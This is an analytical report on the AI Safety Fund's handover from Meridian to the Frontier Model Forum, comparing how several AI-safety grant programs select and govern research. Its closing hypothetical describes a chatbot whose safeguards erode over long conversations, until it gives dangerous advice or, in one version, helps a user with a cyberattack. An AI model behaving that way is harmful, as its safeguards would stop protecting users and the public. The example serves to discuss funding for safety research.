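According to a transition notice on the AI Safety Fund's website, the Forum was valuable because it had a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to new safety priorities. The notice seems to survive only in an unofficial copy by an anonymous publisher, so the exact wording is uncertain. The substance is believable because the Forum announced the results of the recent round, as promised in the notice.

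This reason is awkward for a fund that had promised applicants independence from its funders. The Forum's connections help with some of the work, such as arranging access to models or getting developers to use a finished test. But a researcher who wanted to test something the companies would rather leave untested would see those connections as a reason not to apply.

Nobody seems to have explained who chose the Forum, or whether anyone approached another nonprofit. Meridian was looking for organizations to take over other work at the time, and promised to move every organization it sponsored to another fiscal sponsor. Any search for a new administrator for the fund must have been short, because by 13 June, a month after Meridian's notice, the Frontier Model Forum was writing about "our grant-making work" and had an email address for the fund at its own domain.

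It is also unclear how the money moved. Meridian Prime was a charity, while the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. A closing charity generally has to keep its remaining assets in charitable use. Meridian Prime could have given the money to the Forum under restrictions, or to another charity that pays grants on the Forum's instructions. Alternatively, the donors might have taken their money back and given it again.

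Elsewhere in the wind-down, the Meridian Implementation Fund returned $200,000 to three anonymous donors on 18 June 2025 and sent $175,368 to the Meridian Institute in August. These payments are public because a dissolving nonprofit must list on the IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024) where its assets went. It must also report any role its leaders took in a successor organization. Meridian Prime's schedule should therefore show who received the AI Safety Fund's money, unless the gaps in its financial records prevented this.

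### Who governs and pays for the Forum

Member companies control the Forum's board. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, as republished by Siviq. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the job titles of the six directors, at least four of whom work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs are likely to notice when research might embarrass their employer.

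To join the Forum, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The four philanthropic donors can't meet that condition, so they have no seats. Amazon and Meta have seats, although neither paid into the fund. Moving the fund to the Forum therefore gave Amazon and Meta a formal position above it that the philanthropies lack. The philanthropies may have kept some rights through their gift agreements.

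The Forum's income also comes from the companies, and its current governance page, *Our mission*, lists member fees as its only source of funding. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year, when the Forum had four members for most of the year, and $3 million the next year, when it had six. Both figures are consistent with a fee of $500,000 per member, though the Forum doesn't publish its fee. If that estimate is right, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one company left. The Meridian Institute failed even though 73 grantmakers funded it, but no AI company could have caused its failure alone.

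On its tax return, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors as independent. These were almost certainly the four company executives, because the fifth was its salaried executive director, and the form mainly tests for pay from the nonprofit and transactions with it. A director who works for OpenAI can therefore count as independent, so Meridian Prime's claim that all eight of its directors were independent is weaker evidence than it looks.

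The Forum requires directors to sign its conflict-of-interest policy every year, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties. Such a policy can identify a director whose spouse runs a startup seeking a grant, but every director who works for a company has an employer with an interest in the research.

The Forum once planned to give outsiders some influence. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* promised a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society, but the current version doesn't mention one.

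The Forum was also inexperienced and had no long record of grantmaking. It paid no grants in its first fiscal year, hired its first employee after the executive director in March 2024, and had no audited accounts for that year. By 2025 it had grown, but the $5.2 million it awarded in the fund's second round was still well above its annual operating revenue.

### Who chose the second cohort?

The order of events leaves the answer open.

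| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 and 31 January 2025 | Applications close |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces its closure |
| By 13 June 2025 | The Forum is answering questions about the fund |
| July 2025 | Meridian closes |
| November 2025 | The Forum awards the grants |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the 11 grantees |

The date of Meridian's closure comes from the Meridian Institute's archived website.

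Meridian may have chosen the winners before it closed. It had more than 14 weeks between the last deadline and its closure notice, which is enough time to review 100 proposals if the reviewers are ready. The Forum would then have needed only to sign the contracts and pay the grantees. The transition notice fits this account fairly well, since it describes the Forum as sharing the outcomes of the round and doesn't mention any further review. A delay until November would be unsurprising if the Forum had to move the money, write new contracts and negotiate with university lawyers.

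Meridian's evaluators may instead have ranked the proposals, with the Forum making the final choice. In its annual report, the Forum wrote that the fund awarded the first round but that "the FMF awarded the second round". This may be loose wording, or the Forum may have taken over the decision. Some proposals would also have needed another review after ten months, because a benchmark could have become too easy for the newest models or a team could have lost the person who was going to do the work. Somebody would then have had to pick a replacement.

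Alternatively, Meridian may have barely started, and the Forum may have run the review itself. The Forum's staff was small, but it could have found reviewers quickly because its biosafety working group already brought company experts and outsiders together every two months. Using that group would have put employees of the donor companies in the review. When the Forum announced the winners, it didn't say who had run the review.

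It seems most likely that Meridian ranked the projects and the Forum made the final decision, though there is little evidence. An organization that takes responsibility for $5.2 million in grants would normally check the list before paying, and this would have given the Forum, the companies' own body, a chance to drop a project.

If the Forum did choose the grantees, its staff probably did most of the reviewing. Directors spent about an hour a week on the Forum in its first year, which left little time to read proposals. It is unknown whether the board approved the final list.

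The best evidence of who chose the grantees would be a dated ranking from Meridian's evaluators. If it predates the transfer and its top 11 match the winners, Meridian effectively chose them. Unsuccessful applicants could also help, without the Forum's cooperation, by sharing their rejection letters, which show who rejected them and when. A batch of rejections from Meridian in April 2025 would show that the Forum did not run the whole review.

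Applicants had a stake in the transfer because they had sent their unpublished plans to an outside nonprofit. Some plans probably described how to break the safeguards on a donor's model. If the Forum received the files, more than 100 unpublished proposals passed to a body that the donors govern. Neither organization appears to have said whether it asked applicants for permission or whether company staff could read the proposals.

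### The remaining money

The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks. If the fund totals $12 million, the figure given in the annual report, the first two rounds left about $2.8 million before administrative costs.

Those costs could be large. Meridian Prime's 2024 operating budget was $1.9 million, according to an AI-generated summary on Impala. If all of that came out of the fund, only about $0.9 million would remain. Some of the budget must have paid for other work, so the remainder is probably between $0.9 million and $2.8 million. That would pay for roughly two to six more projects at the second round's average of about $473,000 per grant.

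In the first nine months of 2026, the Forum doesn't appear to have announced any call, award or advisory committee for the fund. Its *Publications* lists six issue briefs from 2026, on subjects such as securing AI agents and sharing information about incidents, but nothing about the fund after the December 2025 announcement. The Forum's current page for the fund no longer has the interest form for future rounds. It has also dropped the statement that the fund is independently administered, which is no longer true.

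The Forum may have spent some of the money without announcing it, or may not have spent it yet. Narrow projects don't need an open call, which would mostly waste people's time when only two or three teams can do the work. But without an open call, whoever defines the bottleneck also more or less picks the grantee, as in the invited first round.

The Forum has sought outside input on other projects. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* asked for public comments by 21 December 2026 on a method for rating ways around a model's safeguards. For its laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, the Forum promised that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results, and that this review would determine whether and when to publish them. The Forum could also ask for comments on its list of bottlenecks, or give an outside board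 similar authority over the remaining grants.

### Other possible successors

When an administrator fails, the donors can turn to another nonprofit, a university or a public funder, or run the program themselves.

| Successor | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Another nonprofit | Keeps the donors at a distance and can continue under the same rules | Takes time to find, charges a fee and may be as fragile as Meridian |
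| A university | Has finance staff, ethics boards and experience of peer review | Its own researchers may want the grants, and it may have company funding |
| A public funder | Doesn't need the donors' money to survive | May be slow, and follows a government's priorities |
| The donors' own body | Can start at once and knows the technology | The companies govern it |

A university would have been an awkward replacement administrator in the middle of this round, because it would have had to exclude its own researchers or send their proposals elsewhere for review. Four of the 11 eventual grantees were universities.

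A public funder was a fairly realistic option. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in the summer of 2025, just as Meridian was closing. In February 2026, OpenAI promised it $7.5 million, with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administering the grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI said its money would not influence the existing selection process and would pay for more projects that had already passed review.

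That is OpenAI's own description, but the timing makes it plausible. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* shows that the British government announced OpenAI's gift on the same day as the first 60 grants. A donor that joins this late has little chance to influence the first round, though it may have more in the next. OpenAI also gave only about a fifth of the £27 million total.

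The Alignment Project's advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). Another member, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. A publicly administered project can still have company ties, but because the members' names are public, anyone can see this tie and ask how the project handles it.

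Anthropic and Microsoft also back the Alignment Project, as does Schmidt Sciences. So at least three of the AI Safety Fund's four company donors were willing to let a public body run a program they helped pay for. They might still have had good reasons not to send this money there. The Alignment Project funds a different kind of research, so it isn't an obvious choice to finish a grant competition on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The fund's philanthropic donors might also have objected to a foreign government taking over the fund.

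The Forum was a defensible caretaker in May 2025, because finding another nonprofit, agreeing on a fee and explaining the unfinished round could easily have taken months while every applicant waited. With more time, another nonprofit would have been the natural choice. The case for keeping the Forum in charge is much weaker once the second round is over, because no applicants are waiting and there is plenty of time to find an outside administrator.

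### Clauses that would protect independence

The donors could have settled most of this in their original agreement with Meridian. They may have tried, but nothing about the transfer suggests that they did.

The agreement could name a backup administrator that had already accepted the job, and bar any donor-controlled organization from choosing grantees. It should also set a trigger for the backup to take over, such as the administrator's reserves falling below three months of spending. A closure notice would come too late, because the staff may leave within weeks. The Meridian Institute's reserves were very probably below that level at the end of September 2024, seven weeks before the first open calls, so the donors could have delayed the calls or moved them to the backup. The donors would also need to check the backup's finances every year, since a funding crisis can hit several nonprofits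 at once.

Ring-fencing means keeping a program's money separate so nobody can use it for anything else. Meridian Prime seems to have done this for the grants. The ring-fencing clause should also set aside enough to pay the staff running the current round until they make the awards, even if their employer is closing. It should cover the records too, because a successor without the scores, conflict declarations and draft contracts may have to restart the review. Storing a copy with the backup administrator would cost very little.

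A standing review panel would probably have made the most difference. Its members would have served fixed terms under the donors' agreement and stayed in place when the administrator changed. They would have signed and dated their ranking, and anyone who departed from it would have had to publish the reason. The Forum's takeover would then have mattered much less, because the Forum would have been funding grants that someone else chose.

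The Forum could still appoint a panel of three or four outside experts. With perhaps two to six projects left to fund, they could read the proposals in a few days.

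## Comparing outside selection with review by company staff

Seven weeks after the launch of the AI Safety Fund, two of its donors, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, announced another $10 million for safety research. OpenAI ran this program itself, without an outside administrator. The shared donors and similar sum make it a good comparison for the fund.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people, and for the team it set up in 2023 to work on the problem. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in the field.

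OpenAI chose the topics and listed weak-to-strong generalization first. This is the study of whether a powerful model can learn the right behavior from a less capable supervisor, and the Superalignment team was working on it too. The list also included interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight and evaluations. Most of these topics concerned future systems, whereas Meridian limited the AI Safety Fund's first grants to deployed models.

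OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the people who would read the proposals. It credits 18 contributors, including the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, so researchers from the team probably did much of the reading.

It's less clear how much of the money was OpenAI's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations. If so, OpenAI's staff chose how to spend another donor's money as well as their employer's.

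The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the program's acceptance rate below 2%. Even if OpenAI had spent the $10 million on five grants of $2 million, that rate would mean more than 250 applications. With smaller grants, there could have been thousands. The AI Safety Fund's open round drew just over 100 applications.

*Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), a note by one of the OpenAI researchers behind the program, gave 18 February 2024 as the application deadline. OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks, so they were due by mid-March. Oxford announced its grant on 13 November, almost nine months after the deadline. OpenAI may still have answered on time, since universities often wait for a signed contract before publicizing a grant.

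OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. The Oxford grant went ahead anyway, presumably because OpenAI still had the money and was obliged to pay it.

Other parts of the program depended more on the team. OpenAI had planned to put grantees in a Slack workspace with its researchers and to hold office hours for them. It also hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond the first year. There seems to be no public account of what happened to these plans, and there appears to have been no second round.

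### OpenAI's grants on mental health and teenagers

OpenAI has been clearer about who reviews its more recent grants. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) identifies the reviewers as "a panel of internal researchers and experts". On the application page, OpenAI (2025) set the awards at $5,000 to $100,000 each.

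More than 1,000 entries arrived in under three weeks. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 15 January 2026, less than four weeks after the deadline. It reported on 28 January that it had done so, but did not give the number of winners or their names in that update.

A larger program followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million in total, up to $1 million per project, for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. "Internal experts and advisors" review the proposals. Some of the advisors may be outsiders, but OpenAI's for-profit company pays for the grants and runs the program. Applications closed on 6 October, and OpenAI plans to notify the winners by 13 November, so there are no grantees to examine yet.

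Two of the ten review criteria can conflict. OpenAI wants projects that complement its "internal research agenda" and can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not the findings favor AI companies. It may also give preference to research on ChatGPT.

The preference for ChatGPT suits OpenAI, which gets research on its own product. OpenAI is also inviting outsiders to look for harm from that product, a more pointed request than any in Meridian's calls. Its staff offered money to study how chatbots affect people emotionally, an awkward subject that Meridian, the outside administrator, had left out.

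Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, take a much harsher view of the mental health program. They note that OpenAI announced it a week after the company's lawyers had denied responsibility for a California teenager's suicide. They have two main complaints about the research itself:

- The grants were too small. The median project grant from the main US funder of mental health research was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. Matias and Epps expect underfunded studies to be inconclusive, which helps a company that wants to avoid liability.
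- OpenAI was holding back its records of how people use its products, which would have helped researchers more than anything else.

OpenAI's teen program largely addresses the complaint that grants are too small, but not the complaint that researchers lack access to company records, since OpenAI didn't offer them any usage data in its announcement. The AI Safety Fund does reasonably well on grant size, with a second-round average of about $473,000, but its administrator, Meridian, had no usage data to offer either.

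### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million fund, also takes money from AI companies. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI put its contribution at about £5.6 million. That is nearly half of the £12 million in new funding the institute announced in February 2026 along with the first 60 grantees.

Selection took three steps, which the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes in some detail:

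1. Applicants sent a short outline of their project. The institute's "research sponsors" read the outlines and judged their quality.
2. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for several weeks on a full proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors then reviewed it, because people who have helped to write a proposal tend to favor it.
3. A selection board made the final decision.

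The institute cut more than 800 applications to 101 and then funded 60 of those. Its staff therefore rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first step, based mostly on outlines of about 1,200 words. Even a careful final panel can't correct the mistake if staff reject a good project at that step.

Company donors could also take part in the review. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" and could set its own grant terms. Anthropic backed the project from the start, so it could have scored applications in the first round, but whether it did isn't public. OpenAI joined too late to have much influence on that round.

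On paper, this gives company donors a more direct role than they had in the AI Safety Fund, which claimed to be independent of its funders. How much that matters depends on how the scores were used, which the institute's guidance doesn't explain. If each funder used them to decide which projects to support with its own money, a project that Anthropic disliked could still have received British government money. If the board combined all the scores, a low score from one funder could have kept a project from being funded.

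The institute planned to decide three to five weeks after the full proposals came in on 15 October 2025. It announced the grantees about four months after that date, though it may have told them earlier.

It also promised applications for another round would open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programs.

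### Four programs side by side

The table covers the AI Safety Fund's open round and three of the other programs. A blank cell means no public source is conclusive on that point.

| | AI Safety Fund, open round | Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI's teen grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the topics | The companies set the focus and Meridian wrote the calls | OpenAI | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, with outside advisers |
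| Who read proposals | Unnamed "grant evaluators" | | OpenAI staff and advisors | Institute staff, then a separate panel; funders could add their own scores |
| Who decided | | | OpenAI | A selection board |
| Time from deadline to award | About ten months | Four weeks promised | Up to five and a half weeks planned | Three to five weeks planned from the full proposal; about four months to the announcement |
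| Total money | More than $5.2 million | $10 million | $5 million | £27 million |
| Size of each grant | Up to $600,000 | $100,000 to $2 million | Up to $1 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Named reviewers | None | | | Advisers named, but not the panel |
| Room for criticism of donors | Critical views don't rule out a grant | | Credible findings count, favorable or not | |
| When the selecting body closed | The Forum took over | At least one grant went ahead | | |

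The blanks for the Alignment Project and the teen grants in the last row are there because neither selecting body has closed.

### What company staff do better

Company researchers know which experiments have failed in-house and which apparent discoveries are not new. Someone who has spent a year attacking a model's safeguards can judge a plan to attack them far better than an administrator who works mostly on agriculture and water. OpenAI's reviewers could also check some claims by running a quick test on the model.

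Company staff are also faster, partly because one company can decide without consulting seven other donors. Thinking Machines, another AI developer, promises in *Safety Research Grants* to review proposals within a week of the deadline. Speed matters a lot when the research concerns deployed models, because a developer may replace a model while the applicant is still waiting for an answer.

A fast review can still be careful. If OpenAI's panel had spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 mental health proposals, the review would have taken about 333 hours, or less than a working week for ten people. Twenty minutes is enough to reject a weak proposal but a bit short for choosing between two good ones.

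Model access is also easier to arrange when a company selects its own grantees. Thinking Machines offers its grantees access and support for up to six months, with regular check-ins. Meridian could only have asked a developer for something similar, and the developer could have refused.

OpenAI also requires its teen grantees to send it an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. People who can change ChatGPT may therefore see a problem well before it appears in a journal. The AI Safety Fund could also get results to developers, as the Virology Capabilities Test shows, but its grantees had to rely on the Forum or on their own contacts.

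### The costs, and what Meridian did about them

The most obvious drawback of staff review is that one company's agenda decides which research gets funded. When OpenAI asks for research that complements its internal agenda, only OpenAI knows what that agenda is. Its staff could reject a good study on the grounds that the company was already doing similar work, and nobody outside could check whether that was true or whether the internal work would ever be published.

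Meridian probably removed the simplest form of this problem, since no single company both wrote the topics and picked the grantees. It didn't remove the agenda the companies shared, such as a preference for studying misuse by outsiders over the conduct of AI companies.

Staff review also shows the company what its critics are planning. Applicants to the teen program must describe their methods, timetable, other funding and anything the project depends on. If an applicant plans to compare ChatGPT with a competitor's chatbot, OpenAI learns how the comparison will be done. It could fix the weak spots before the test begins, which would help users but make the product look safer than it had been. There's no evidence that OpenAI has used proposals this way.

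Meridian reduced this problem by receiving the proposals itself, although it never ruled out using company employees as evaluators. This protection also ended if the Forum received the files when it took over from Meridian.

Self-censorship is harder to assess because nobody records the proposals that researchers decide not to write. A researcher who hopes for a second grant, or for early access to the next model, has a reason to pick a less critical question. Meridian's promise about critical views would have reassured some applicants. OpenAI's criterion for the teen grants is better in one respect, because it covers unfavorable findings as well as critical opinions. But OpenAI's own panel decides whether a proposal meets the criterion.

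Overall, Meridian reduced self-censorship without getting rid of it. Its grantees still took company money and still needed company models.

Outside selection could do little about public trust. Matias and Epps report from their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. Learning that OpenAI's money had first gone through a nonprofit in Colorado would hardly reassure them. Research that depends on these families needs a different source of funds.

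Publication rules vary within both kinds of program. OpenAI expected its Fast Grants recipients to publish or otherwise release their results. It strongly encourages publication for the teen grants but doesn't require it. The Forum promised that results from the AI Safety Fund would be public, while the UK AI Security Institute told applicants to the Alignment Project that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project. Researchers who want to publish would need to check the contract under either kind of program.

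### Which weaknesses come with outside selection?

The Alignment Project helps to separate the problems that any outside administrator would have from those that the AI Safety Fund created for itself.

Outside selection may always be slower than a decision by one company's staff, but much of the AI Safety Fund's delay was specific to that fund. The Alignment Project took about five months from the first deadline to the public announcement, even though it required an outline and a full proposal and gave shortlisted applicants several weeks of help. The AI Safety Fund had a simpler application but took about ten months, probably because its administrator was closing.

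Choosing Meridian also contributed to the lack of expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has recruited more than 100 technical staff, so it can judge many proposals without asking a donor's employees. The institute still has ties to AI companies, since some of its senior staff used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But former employees no longer depend on the company for their salary, and most probably know enough to recognize a self-serving objection.

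Meridian and the Forum also chose secrecy. The UK AI Security Institute published its stages of review, the number of applications that passed each stage, and a standard contract. The project's home page lists seven expert advisers with their positions, including a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The institute hasn't named the panel that read the full proposals, which would be more useful than naming advisers, but Meridian and the Forum could easily have disclosed as much as it did.

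The narrow scope is partly unavoidable, because every fund has to leave something out. The Alignment Project concentrates on ways to prevent harm from AI systems that don't do what people intend, but it also accepts governance and policy studies if they fit its priorities. Meridian's calls covered only technical research. An administrator can include governance and policy studies even when companies help to pay.

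Outside selection doesn't seem able to avoid dependence on the companies, at least while they supply both the money and the models. The Alignment Project's grantees can receive computing resources from Amazon and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Even grantees chosen by an outside body may therefore rely on a donor for resources they need to do their work. The best protection is to have several suppliers and enough public money to continue the work if one withdraws.

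The comparison is more mixed on continuity. Government bodies don't usually run out of money the way Meridian did, but they can change their plans, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows. The AI Safety Fund's donors could still have avoided what happened after Meridian ran out of money, when the companies' own industry body took charge of the fund's money. The Alignment Project had already awarded its first-round money to researchers by the time the UK AI Security Institute called another round in 2026 unlikely.

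### One proposal, three routes

An invented example can help compare the programs' real rules. Suppose a university researcher notices that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. After a few hundred messages, the model gives dangerous advice it would have refused at the start. She wants $400,000 for a year's work measuring how often this happens, testing rival models for the same flaw, and publishing the results. The flaw affects many kinds of advice, so she can write a version of the proposal for each program.

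For OpenAI's teen grants, the applicant writes about teenagers who ask for advice on extreme dieting. Her proposal fits very well, since OpenAI wants research on safeguards and may prefer projects on ChatGPT. The panel can reproduce the flaw within a day, and she should have an answer by mid-November.

If OpenAI funds the researcher, she gets quick help from people who understand the model. If it rejects her, OpenAI still knows about the flaw and she has no money to study it. OpenAI doesn't give status updates to unsuccessful applicants, so she won't find out whether the panel thought the study was weak, already had a similar project or disliked the comparison with rivals. OpenAI might also fix the flaw immediately, which would be best for teenagers, but outsiders might never learn how long it had been there.

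For the AI Safety Fund's 2024 cybersecurity call, an applicant writes about a user who gradually talks an OpenAI model into helping with a cyberattack. The model is deployed, so she can pay for access like any other customer and start without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could still close her account if her tests break its terms of use.

She would have had a decent chance. The winners included Faculty AI's automated red teaming project and a FAR.AI project that may test how well safeguards withstand attack. But none of the winning projects' titles names a company or product, so she might sensibly leave ChatGPT out of her title.

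The delay is a bigger problem, because a researcher who applies in January 2025 hears back in November, when OpenAI may have replaced the model she wanted to test. By then the Forum is in charge of the fund, and one of the Forum's directors works for OpenAI. The researcher agreed to send her plan to Meridian, and she may never learn who else has read it.

**The Alignment Project.** In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for projects that develop protections. A study that only exposes a flaw is therefore a poor fit. The institute accepts work on new threats if it is relevant and likely to be useful, so the applicant adds a second half to her proposal, on how to keep safeguards stable over long conversations. If she makes the shortlist, a research sponsor helps her improve the plan.

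OpenAI might be able to score her proposal in a later round, now that it is a funder. If the funders choose separately, a public funder could still pay for her project even if OpenAI scored it badly. She should ask which funder's contract she would be signing, because the publication terms may depend on it. She would also need an employer that can cover her costs, since grantees normally receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones.

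The same institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was a better match. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it supports research on misuse and on attempts to get around safeguards. Its limit is £200,000 (about $268,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift), so she would have to cut a third of her budget. She would probably drop the comparison with rival models, which is a pity because it is the part OpenAI is least likely to do and publish itself.

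If she mainly wants the flaw fixed, she should report it to OpenAI at once, and she doesn't need a grant to do that. She needs the grant to find out how common the flaw is, how other models compare and whether the fix works. A public funder with no product to defend is the best choice for that work. But of her three routes, only OpenAI's own program was taking applications in early October 2026, since the Alignment Project was closed and the AI Safety Fund had no open call.
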